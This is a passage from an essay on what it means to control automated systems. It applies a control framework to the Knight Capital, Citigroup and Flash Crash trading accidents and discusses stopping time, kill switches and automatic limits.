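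The party's system also needs a working control loop. Sensing fails when a bus company counts only the passengers who use its app and then cuts routes that elderly people depend on. Acting fails when a doctor prescribes the right antibiotic but the patient receives it too late. Deciding can fail even if every component works. For example, a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and feeds it back, louder each time, until nobody can hear the person talking. Chin and colleagues classify the 2010 Flash Crash as this kind of deciding failure, a rapid feedback loop among algorithms without AI.

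The third condition is requisite variety, the need for enough different responses. Chin and colleagues extend it to cover where and when a response is available. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force had aircraft but operated only during business hours, so it had to call on the French and Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. The number of problems also matters, since a company that can deal with any one complaint may be unable to deal with a thousand at once.

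The fourth condition is that the goals pursued by the parts of a system are compatible wherever they affect each other. Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for deliveries, and counts a parcel as delivered when its barcode is scanned at the right address. A driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel. The driver reliably gets what he wants, so he is in control, but the company is not. A driver who wants to learn the guitar in the evenings causes no such problem, because that goal doesn't affect the company's.

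Parts of a system can also conflict when neither has authority over the other and neither is dishonest. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon used programs to price the same book. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), seller A charged 0.9983 times the next cheapest price, and seller B charged 1.270589 times the cheapest price. B presumably charged more because it did not have the book and planned to buy A's copy if an order came in. With no other sellers, each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. From $35, the price of a second-hand copy, 57 rounds would take the price past $23 million, roughly what the book reached.

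Either program would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. Seller A was meant to be the cheapest and succeeded every time, but nobody was going to buy the book. So A achieved its lower goal but not the higher goal it was supposed to serve. Chin and colleagues treat the sellers as parts of Amazon's marketplace, which was also worse off because it exists to sell books.

One accident can involve the failure of more than one condition for control, depending on how an investigator describes it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. The accident showed a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the temperature. It also showed a conflict of goals, because NASA was under pressure to fly 24 missions a year and had put launching quickly ahead of launching safely. An engineer who considers only the first description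 will improve the seal without changing the schedule.

### A yes-or-no function

Chin and colleagues condense the framework into a function with two inputs, a goal g and a system s:

f(g, s) = yes or no.

f(g, s) is yes if the goal g is plausible and the system s has a high chance of achieving it. A party is in control of the goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) is yes. It is in control without qualification if it only ever sets goals and chooses systems that give a yes. Under this framework, a party in control may still miss its goal, because a high chance of success is not a guarantee.

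The formula does not mention the party, and this omission matters because different parties have different systems available. Two households may both want their rooms at 20 degrees when only one has a boiler powerful enough to heat them to that temperature. A party can also have control over some of its goals but not others. Chin and colleagues use the Titanic as an example. The captain lost the ship and his life. Some passengers lost their belongings and their chance of arriving on time, but they kept control of two higher goals, staying alive and getting to America.

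The Flash Crash shows how the method works in a market. According to Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared as they fell. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but, according to later research, did not cause it.

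One large investor was selling index futures at the time. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes how the investor's broker used a program that sold at about 9% of market volume, regardless of price or time. This is the same kind of rule as the volume participation algorithm that MacKenzie described. The Chicago exchange where the futures traded had a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move past a set limit. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) reports that Chicago used its circuit breaker and the New York Stock Exchange did not, although New York did slow trading in individual shares.

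The table puts the question to four parties. The last column gives each of them a second goal.

| Party | First goal | In control of it? | A second goal, and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm handling the sale | Sell the client's whole block | Yes. The program keeps selling as long as other people trade. | Sell without pushing the price down: no, because the program ignored the price. |
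| Futures exchange | Pause its own market if prices move too far | Yes. Its circuit breaker did this. | Keep share prices sensible on other exchanges: no, because its rule did not apply there. |
| Regulator | Keep prices orderly during the collapse | No. It could not investigate and act within minutes. | Make such collapses rarer: possibly, over several years. |
| Pension saver | Have enough to retire on in 20 years | Yes, if she can leave her savings invested. | Sell at a fair price in the middle of the fall: no. |

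*Market Microstructure Knowledge* attributes the crash to a failure in each layer of the market, from the investor and the broker to the market makers and the exchanges, in highly uncertain conditions. This is compatible with the three "yes" answers in the table, because a firm can do what it set out to do and still contribute to an outcome that nobody wanted.

For the saver, the answer is yes, with two qualifications. Prices recovered rapidly, but *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) adds that the crash still exposed investors to extreme risks that are hard to evaluate. The framework also excludes goals that people reach by chance alone. A saver who deliberately chose investments she would not need to sell on a bad day has a system for reaching her goal, while one who tried to sell in a panic but could not remember her password was lucky, even if both have the same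 balance that evening.

The second goals show that whether a system counts as under control depends heavily on whose goal is chosen. Someone could reassure the public by citing the exchange and its pause, or alarm them by citing the regulator during the collapse, and be right either way. People using the framework have to state which goal they chose, which is useful, but the framework doesn't settle whose goal should matter most.

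### How long people have been losing control

On this definition, loss of control began long before AI. Chin and colleagues consider it common, and their examples include missed trains, damaged goods, lost elections and epidemics. They do not think anyone can eliminate it. They care more about whether a failure dies away or grows, and whether the people affected can set new goals and rebuild.

Chin's 2025 paper had already used the Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, while noting that nobody died and humans lost no autonomy. The market collapsed in minutes, but the move to automated high-frequency trading that made this possible had happened over years, without anyone having to decide on a particular day to hand the market over.

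Under this framework, then, some systems without AI already run beyond human control, for some people and some goals. This is a weaker claim than Winner's or O'Reilly's. People can also lose control when no automated system is involved, as when someone misses a train, so the long history of lost control is by itself little evidence about machines.

In Chin and colleagues' function, control is an ability, and an able person sometimes fails. This answers the most obvious objection to the definition, that it turns every missed goal into a loss of control and so makes the term mean no more than "disappointment". A commuter who catches her train on 99 days out of 100 has a reliable system, and f(g, s) remains yes on the day she misses it. If she then takes the next train and arrives at work before her meeting, she has also kept control of the goal that mattered more.

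The reply is sound, but their own examples undermine it because they count single failures, such as missed trains and lost elections, as losses of control. A party with an even chance of winning an election could not reliably win it in the first place, so it did not lose control when it lost the election. The definition works better if it reserves "loss of control" for cases where someone loses the ability to achieve a goal reliably, as when a commuter's only railway line closes.

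The other main objection is that the word "reliably" has no fixed threshold. Chin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that what counts as reliable depends on the context, so they leave the threshold to those who set the goal. They give the example of computer engineers, who may require equipment to work within set conditions 95% of the time.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a market counts as under control, and an exchange that sets its own goal can also choose a standard it is sure to meet. American stock exchanges are open for about 1,640 hours a year. If the standard is orderly prices for 95% of that time, the market may be disorderly for 82 hours a year, and a half-hour collapse falls well within the limit. If the standard is 99.99%, the limit is about ten minutes, and the same collapse exceeds it by lasting about three times as long.

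A single threshold for every system would be worse, because people wouldn't accept the same failure rate from a ventilator as from a vending machine. But a function that returned a probability would be more informative than one that returned yes or no. People could then see, for example, that a system achieves its goal 97% of the time, and argue about whether that is good enough.

Winner's idea of reverse adaptation is a harder problem for this definition. If people gradually come to want whatever their systems supply, they will set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so by this definition they will be in control. Chin and colleagues do discuss shifting goals, such as those of a research community that starts by wanting good research and ends by wanting as many publications as possible. They count such a shift as a failure when the new goal is unattainable or threatens a higher one.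 Winner's schools would therefore count as a failure only as long as somebody still wants pupils to write well. By design, the framework does not include a test of whether goals are good, so it cannot be used to detect the loss that worried Winner most.

### The control paradox

People usually adopt a machine to get more control over something, then worry that the machine has taken control away. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci named this pattern in *The Control Paradox* (2020), and he also finds it in politics. According to The Living Library's summary of his argument, voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better but may then feel disempowered, which could help explain populism. Di Nucci thinks a better understanding of delegation might help.

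Chin and colleagues take from Di Nucci the idea that more control in one area tends to go with less in another. Their hierarchy of goals helps explain this, because someone can give up control of small things to gain control of a larger one. A shepherd with a dog does not decide where each sheep steps, but he can move the whole flock, which he could hardly do alone. A manager who dictates every step of a researcher's work will be obeyed but will probably get worse research.

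Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between alignment and variety. The more tightly a company holds its drivers to its rules, the less they can improvise when a road is closed, but if it gives them complete freedom, they may use it for their own purposes. No balance is best in all conditions, so the company has to keep adjusting it.

A saver can make the same kind of trade with a single instruction. Suppose she owns a share worth $40 and tells her broker to sell it at whatever price is available if it ever falls to $36. In an ordinary decline, this limits her loss to about $4 without her having to watch the market. But in a sudden collapse, the price may fall past $36 when the next buyer is offering only $20, and her broker will sell at that price. If the price is back at $40 half an hour later, she has lost half her money through an instruction she gave to protect it. She gained control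 over small losses but gave up some control over large ones, possibly without realising it.

### Whether anyone ever controlled a social system

All this assumes that people can control markets and governments at least some of the time. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss at length, reject that assumption. They call control a "fantasy" that is now collapsing. They argue that an outsider can only "perturb" a social system, not command it, and that the system's own workings determine what happens next.

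Their view draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who borrowed the term autopoiesis, or self-creation, from biology. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Niklas Luhmann* (2022), the biologists Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana coined it in 1972 for the way living cells reproduce and organise themselves. Luhmann used it to describe society as a set of closed systems of communication that reproduce themselves by repeating their own operations. A regulator's speech, for example, affects the market only when traders take it into account in buying and selling, and they may interpret it very differently from what the regulator intended. *Autopoietic modernism* (Watson, 2025), a related essay on the novelist Robert Musil, treats the comparison with living things as structural and does not claim that institutions are literally alive.

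*From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) presents an earlier, milder version of this view. It argues that people cannot control an economy as they control a car, because effects are often out of proportion to their causes. The economy may barely respond to a large intervention, then change abruptly near a tipping point. The paper recommends working with the system's own tendencies. For instance, driver-assistance devices that slightly change how cars respond to one another can smooth traffic somewhat without anyone directing it.

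Watson and Brezovec likewise recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions instead of issuing orders. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. For example, a delivery company can get parcels delivered on time by offering its drivers a bonus, which they respond to for their own reasons, without steering the trucks itself. Chin and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a system well enough to intervene and reliably get what they want has imperfect but meaningful control. They add that people who give up the word "control" can no longer distinguish a government that can steer its economy from one that cannot.

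That is a good reason to keep the word, but it does not prove that anyone controls a given market. That still depends on whether intervention works "reliably". If a regulator changes the rules and the effects are mostly what it expected, the framework applies and Watson and Brezovec are too pessimistic. If the effects are as likely to be harmful as helpful, the regulator has only disturbed the market and, by the framework's own standard, does not control it.

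## Whether a power to stop counts if it cannot be used in time

A firm has far more power over its own trading program than a regulator has over a market, because it owns the computers and can switch them off without asking anyone. Knight Capital had this power and still lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying them, so no court tested them. But they mostly concern matters of record, such as which code was on which computer and when a message went out.

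### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems for sending orders to the market was a router called SMARS, which took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent order was filled. The fault was in ordinary, hand-written code.

The problem began years earlier with a function called Power Peg, which kept a running count of the shares it had traded. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, the count reached 1,000 after ten purchases and the buying stopped. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step earlier in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep buying after an order was filled if anything started it, but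 nothing did for seven years.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote code to take part. To switch it on, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Knight began copying the new code to the router's eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. As a result, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server and the new code on the other seven.

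The first signs were 97 e-mails that one of Knight's systems sent to staff before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. They named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff did not generally read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Trading began at 9:30, and over the next 45 minutes 212 customer orders reached the defective code. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers already had their shares, but that information never reached the router, which kept sending child orders. Those child orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. The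 losses on these positions nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. While the router was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly and went back to the previous version, a natural response when trouble follows a software change. But the previous version contained Power Peg, which had been harmless only because no order carried the flag. Customers' orders now carried it, so the seven servers began to malfunction like the faulty one.

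### Stopping time

For a person overseeing a machine, the time needed to stop it has four parts:

stopping time = detection + diagnosis + decision + action.

People have effective control over a particular harm only if this total is shorter than the time the fault takes to make the harm unacceptable. Making the comparison requires a threshold for unacceptable harm, and there are several possible thresholds in the Knight case.

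While the router made about 1,480 trades a second, Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion, counting both what it had bought and what it had sold. They grew by about $148 million a minute on average. The pace probably rose when the other seven servers joined in, so growth in the early minutes was probably below that average.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where these positions collected. The router would have passed that limit in 0.8 seconds at its average rate, and in eight seconds at a tenth of that rate. No supervisor could notice an unexpected fault, understand it and stop it in that time. Knight had survived a loss of $7.5 million in an earlier accident. At the average loss of about $10 million a minute, it had some 44 seconds to keep the loss to that amount. Stopping within 45 minutes was just soon enough to save the firm. Knight's power to stop still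 had some value, because another half-hour at the same rate would have cost about $300 million more.

Knight had formal control throughout, since it owned the router, employed the people who ran it, and had undisputed authority to disconnect it. The table shows what was missing at each step.

| Step | What Knight had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 97 e-mails before the opening; senior staff who saw large positions building up at the opening | Automatic alerts; a screen that displayed the limits; accurate figures during heavy trading |
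| Diagnosis | A technology team working on the fault | A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router; an account that did not mix positions from several sources |
| Decision | The authority to disconnect | Guidance on when to use it |
| Action | The ability to stop the router by hand | A stop that worked automatically when positions passed a limit |

Knight could have skipped the diagnosis, because disconnecting a router stops it from trading whatever the fault is. Knight's staff instead searched for the cause while the router went on trading. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, a technician would have had to decide on the spot to cut off a system that handled at least 1% of all US share trading, and to justify that decision if the fault turned out to be trivial.

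Speed does not fully explain the Knight accident either. The first e-mail arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, so Knight could have corrected the fault before the first bad trade if somebody had read it and found the forgotten server. Wiener's driver, by contrast, hits the wall because he has no time to react. The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident. Regulators write with hindsight, and the importance of the 97 e-mails was harder to see in a full inbox than it was afterwards. Still, these were simple precautions, and they weaken the case for treating Knight as proof that fast programs are beyond anyone's control.

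Knight could have had effective control of its router, but on 1 August it did not, even if the reason was carelessness. The accident supports the claim that an automated system ran beyond its owner's control for 45 minutes, but not the stronger claim that nobody could have controlled it.

Knight had also had a more expensive warning. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend rehearsal of its disaster plans. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. These were reasonable repairs to one system, but Knight did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The SEC faulted it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

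### Automatic limits and kill switches

US regulators knew before Knight's accident how much a faulty program could do unnoticed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the fault, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million before anyone starts to diagnose the problem or decide what to do.

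The rule therefore requires brokers to have pre-trade controls reasonably designed to block orders that appear mistaken or that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must manage these controls itself, with limited exceptions for other registered brokers, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule also ended "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under its name without any checks of its own.

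Brokers had to comply from July 2011, with a few more months allowed for some requirements, so the whole rule applied to Knight on the day of the accident. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient. The review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, and it did not consider what would happen if the router failed. Many of Knight's checks examined customers' orders before they reached the router, and correctly found nothing wrong with them. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this was different from stating that Knight complied.

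One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their results passed a set limit, but nobody had linked the router to a similar safeguard.

The SEC (2013) announced the resulting $12 million penalty as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had already lost $460 million, so the penalty can have added little to its reasons for being careful. The legal duty to have controls let the regulator punish Knight afterwards, but it did not stop any orders on the day.

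The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", and traders call it a kill switch. Exchanges need one too. The EU's rules for trading venues, which Better Regulation reproduces, require an exchange to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders, and to limit how many orders each member can send per second.

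A kill switch shortens only the last of the four steps, because somebody still has to notice the fault and decide to press the switch. It also cancels only orders that have not yet been filled, so it could have kept Knight's $6.65 billion of positions from growing but could not have removed them. Shen treats it as a last resort and one of the few controls that people should operate by hand. He thinks most of the others have to be automatic. He adds that a trading system that runs smoothly in a test with five shares may not with 500, and that a kill switch may then fail just when the firm needs it.

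EU firms therefore need automatic limits as well. ESMA explained in its 2026 briefing that they must have "hard blocks", which traders cannot override and which stop any order that exceeds set limits on price, value or volume. The regulator also strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader at a lower threshold but let them continue. Other limits cap how many messages a firm sends and how often a strategy may repeat itself without a person stepping in. Both the trader and an independent risk team must watch the trading in real time.

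ESMA expects a firm to add up the child orders that an algorithm sends and check that the total does not exceed the parent order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. At Knight, this check would have blocked the 1,001st share in the example above. ESMA's briefing is not binding, although the regulation behind it is.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business made a mistake. The business had both kinds of block, was required to have a kill switch, and had several teams watching its orders. Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

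According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. They typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the size, but a data feed was down. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

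A warning box then appeared with 711 lines, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked to override all the soft blocks without reading the rest. A final box gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An approver with the power to cancel everything had now approved the sale three times. The FCA's table of what happened to the orders shows how much the automatic controls did without anyone's help:

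| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped these orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm did not accept these, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended these after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped these | 42 | $24.6 billion |

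The algorithm was built to spread its sales over the day, which also helped. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the amount entered and 24 times the amount intended. The main index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The staff responsible for noticing the problem did not do so in time. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warning box appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none of them on. Its staff saw the market falling, so they rang other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out why. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that a separate team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended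 orders. The team sent an e-mail at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had dealt with the problem, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a position $1.9 billion away from the one they expected. The sale had begun at 08:56:40, so detection took more than ten minutes. It took another three and a half minutes to diagnose the error, decide what to do and act, including several failed attempts to cancel. At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, the algorithm had sold the intended $58 million in roughly 35 seconds.

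Citigroup's accident is evidence that automatic limits help, but also that firms shouldn't rely on the ones they happen to have. Without the hard blocks, far more of the basket would have reached the market. But the London desk lacked the most useful limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the whole sale before it began. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, and London had still not adopted it nine years later.

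The PRA added that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but not how an order passed from one to the next. Methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to identify unsafe control actions in a design before an accident, are meant to find gaps like this.

Citigroup, like Knight, had a smaller accident first. In May 2018 a client asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which should not have moved the price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw one rejection, split that order in two and sent the first part, a purchase of 2 million shares. They noticed only after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The alert screen had not ranked its messages by size or urgency, and the bank concluded that it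 should. Four years later, staff again failed to pick out the alerts that mattered. The PRA does credit Citigroup with fixing most of the weaknesses that its own auditors and risk staff found in this period.

### Who controls an automatic stop

An automatic stop carries out a decision somebody made earlier. According to the delegation argument, this counts as human control if the person chose the limit carefully and can still change it. One of Citigroup's limits shows how easily the second condition can lapse. Its algorithm suspended sales of any share whose price had moved too far since the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, a trading desk raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable, since a 5% limit would have kept interrupting legitimate trades. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next 26 months, even after the emergency had passed.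 On 2 May 2022 this control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found it would have suspended more at 5%.

Keeping a limit suitable is also a control loop, and its stopping time is how long people take to notice that the limit no longer fits, work out a better one and install it. Citigroup could act quickly enough, since it went back to 5% four days after the accident, but it took more than two years to detect the problem. The people responsible for the limit had formal control of it throughout, but for most of that time they had no more effective control than Knight's staff had of their router.

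Shen suggests what it would take to do better, using the example of a program that rejects any order above $128 million, a rule that takes two lines of code. Somebody has to know who chose that figure and why, who approved it, and who can overwrite it. They should also watch how the limit performs. If it often rejects genuine orders, it may be too low, and if no order in recent quarters has exceeded 30% of it, it may be too high to catch a typing error. ESMA likewise expects firms to count how often their limits take effect and to revise them periodically, but lets each firm choose the interval.

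A firm that sets a limit on basket size is deciding how large a mistake to let through. After its accident, Citigroup gave London a limit of $4 billion, the same as New York's. This would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but if a trader meant to sell $58 million and entered $3 billion, the order would still pass unless one of the other blocks stopped it. A much lower limit would catch that error too, but it would also stop large baskets that clients wanted to sell.

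The firm makes much of that decision. Under ESMA's guidance, a firm sets its hard blocks at its own discretion, taking into account its risk appetite and market conditions. The US rule also generally lets the broker choose appropriate thresholds. Yet some of the harm falls on other people. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones, but none of them had any say in where Knight set its limits or whether it connected them to a system that would enforce them.

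An automatic stop can therefore restore human control, but only to the people who set the limit, over the harms they had in mind, and for as long as they keep the limit up to date. Everyone else depends on regulators to make those people careful. The two British fines came to about £62 million, more than Citigroup had lost from the error, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss. The FCA also based its fine on the revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got the basket limit and London did not, so the fine covered nine years without the limit as well as fourteen minutes of selling.

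Even a well-chosen limit of this kind covers only one firm's orders. Exchange-wide pauses exist partly because prices can collapse while every firm is within its own limits.

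## Whether controlled parts can make an uncontrolled whole

A market can apparently run out of control while most of the people in it keep control of their own programs. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, almost $1 trillion of share value disappeared within minutes. The crash began on a Chicago futures exchange run by CME Group, which had limits on credit, order size and price in place that day. CME Group (2010) reported that October that these limits all "operated as designed".

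### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, with staff of the SEC. Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company that the press later identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are index futures that gain or lose $50 each time the S&P 500 moves by one point. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio. The company's selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

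The program finished in about twenty minutes because trading was much heavier than average while it ran. If that day's 5.7 million contracts had traded evenly over the main 6¾ hours of trading, the program would have sold about 1,270 a minute and taken roughly an hour.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who bought futures in Chicago while selling shares, or units of a fund that tracks the same index as the futures. The arbitrageurs' trades spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

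The high-frequency firms soon resold what they had bought, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The prices of the futures and the index fund had each already fallen by about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

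The exchange's circuit breaker, called stop logic, then paused futures trading for five seconds. Traders can leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses trading when such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Buyers returned, an auction set a new starting price, and by 2:55 the futures were back to where they had been before the plunge.

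Many shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. According to a separate paper by CME Group, these included Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture. The New York Stock Exchange switched each of them to its slower auction, and orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. It fell to one cent because the only offers left were "stub quotes", absurd prices posted by market makers who did not want to trade and never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices so extreme that the exchanges later cancelled them.

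### A toy model of the feedback

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary published the day after the regulators' main report, identifies a feedback loop in these events. The program's selling raised trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster.

A toy model shows when such a loop settles down and when it runs away. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the day. Let B be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons. Suppose fast traders resell each contract the program sells k times within the same minute. Each sale by the program then adds 1 + k to the volume, and the program's sales in the next minute are

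next sales = 0.09 × (B + (1 + k) × current sales).

With B = 100,000, the program sells 9,000 contracts in its first minute. The table shows what happens after that if it has an unlimited number to sell.

| Resales of each contract (k) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 9,810 | 9,883 | 9,889 | 9,890 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 13,860 | 16,484 | 17,902 | 19,565 |
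| 9 | 9,000 | 17,100 | 24,390 | 30,951 | 90,000 |
| 12 | 9,000 | 19,530 | 31,850 | 46,265 | Grows without limit |

Whether sales settle or keep growing depends on 0.09 × (1 + k), the number of extra sales next minute that each sale causes. If it is below 1, each round of extra sales is smaller than the one before, and sales settle at 0.09 × B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)). If it is above 1, which happens once k exceeds about 10.1, each round is larger than the one before. The closer k gets to that threshold, the more each further increase raises the long-run rate. Raising k from 0 to 5 resales roughly doubles the rate, while raising it from 5 to 9 more than quadruples it.

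The person who set the program to 9% knew one of the two numbers in that product. The second number depended on how often other traders would resell the contracts that afternoon, which nobody could have looked up in advance. A firm can therefore test its own rule thoroughly and still not know whether the loop the rule will join is stable.

The real program had only 75,000 contracts to sell. In the model, it would finish in the eighth minute with k = 0 and in the fourth with k = 9 or k = 12. A real sale can therefore be dangerous without crossing the threshold, and one that does cross it soon runs out of contracts to sell. The model also contains no prices. It shows how selling can speed up, but to explain a 3% fall we would also need to explain why buyers ran out.

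### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected to the emphasis on one sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, that the program had sold them in small lots, and that other traders did not know how many more it would sell. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program made less than 5% of all sales. More than half of its selling came while the market was rising again.

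The last two figures help check the toy model. A program that sets its sales by the previous minute's volume falls below its target share when volume jumps. If volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old figure is only 4.5% of the new one, so a share below 5% does not prove that the program broke its rule. But it does mean that other traders made more than 95% of the sales when prices were falling fastest. And since the program sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, its selling cannot have been enough to crash the market by itself. CME had an interest in defending its exchange and a customer's orders, but the regulators' own figure of about 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45 agrees with CME's account.

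*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used confidential records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how much it held. Some accounts bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and the paper classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts took part in about a third of the trading on an ordinary day, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with slower market makers, they always held fewer than 6,000, while the fund company was selling more than twelve times that many.

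Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the high-frequency traders' buying and selling with price changes second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the previous three days.

On that evidence, these firms did not suddenly panic, but they could still do harm. Just before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought, and prices fell further. Because each firm prudently kept its holdings small, the group could not absorb a large sale. If the firms behaved normally during the crash, a supervisor who watched only one firm's program for unusual behaviour would have noticed little. However, the study does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of it.

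Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, proposed a different mechanism. Arbitrageurs normally link the markets, so a seller in Chicago can reach buyers everywhere. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call "suggestive" evidence that this link failed shortly before the crash, leaving the seller with only the buyers in one market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the large seller as a victim who lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million (roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale) by selling at poor prices. He adds that the true cause of the crash is still unknown.

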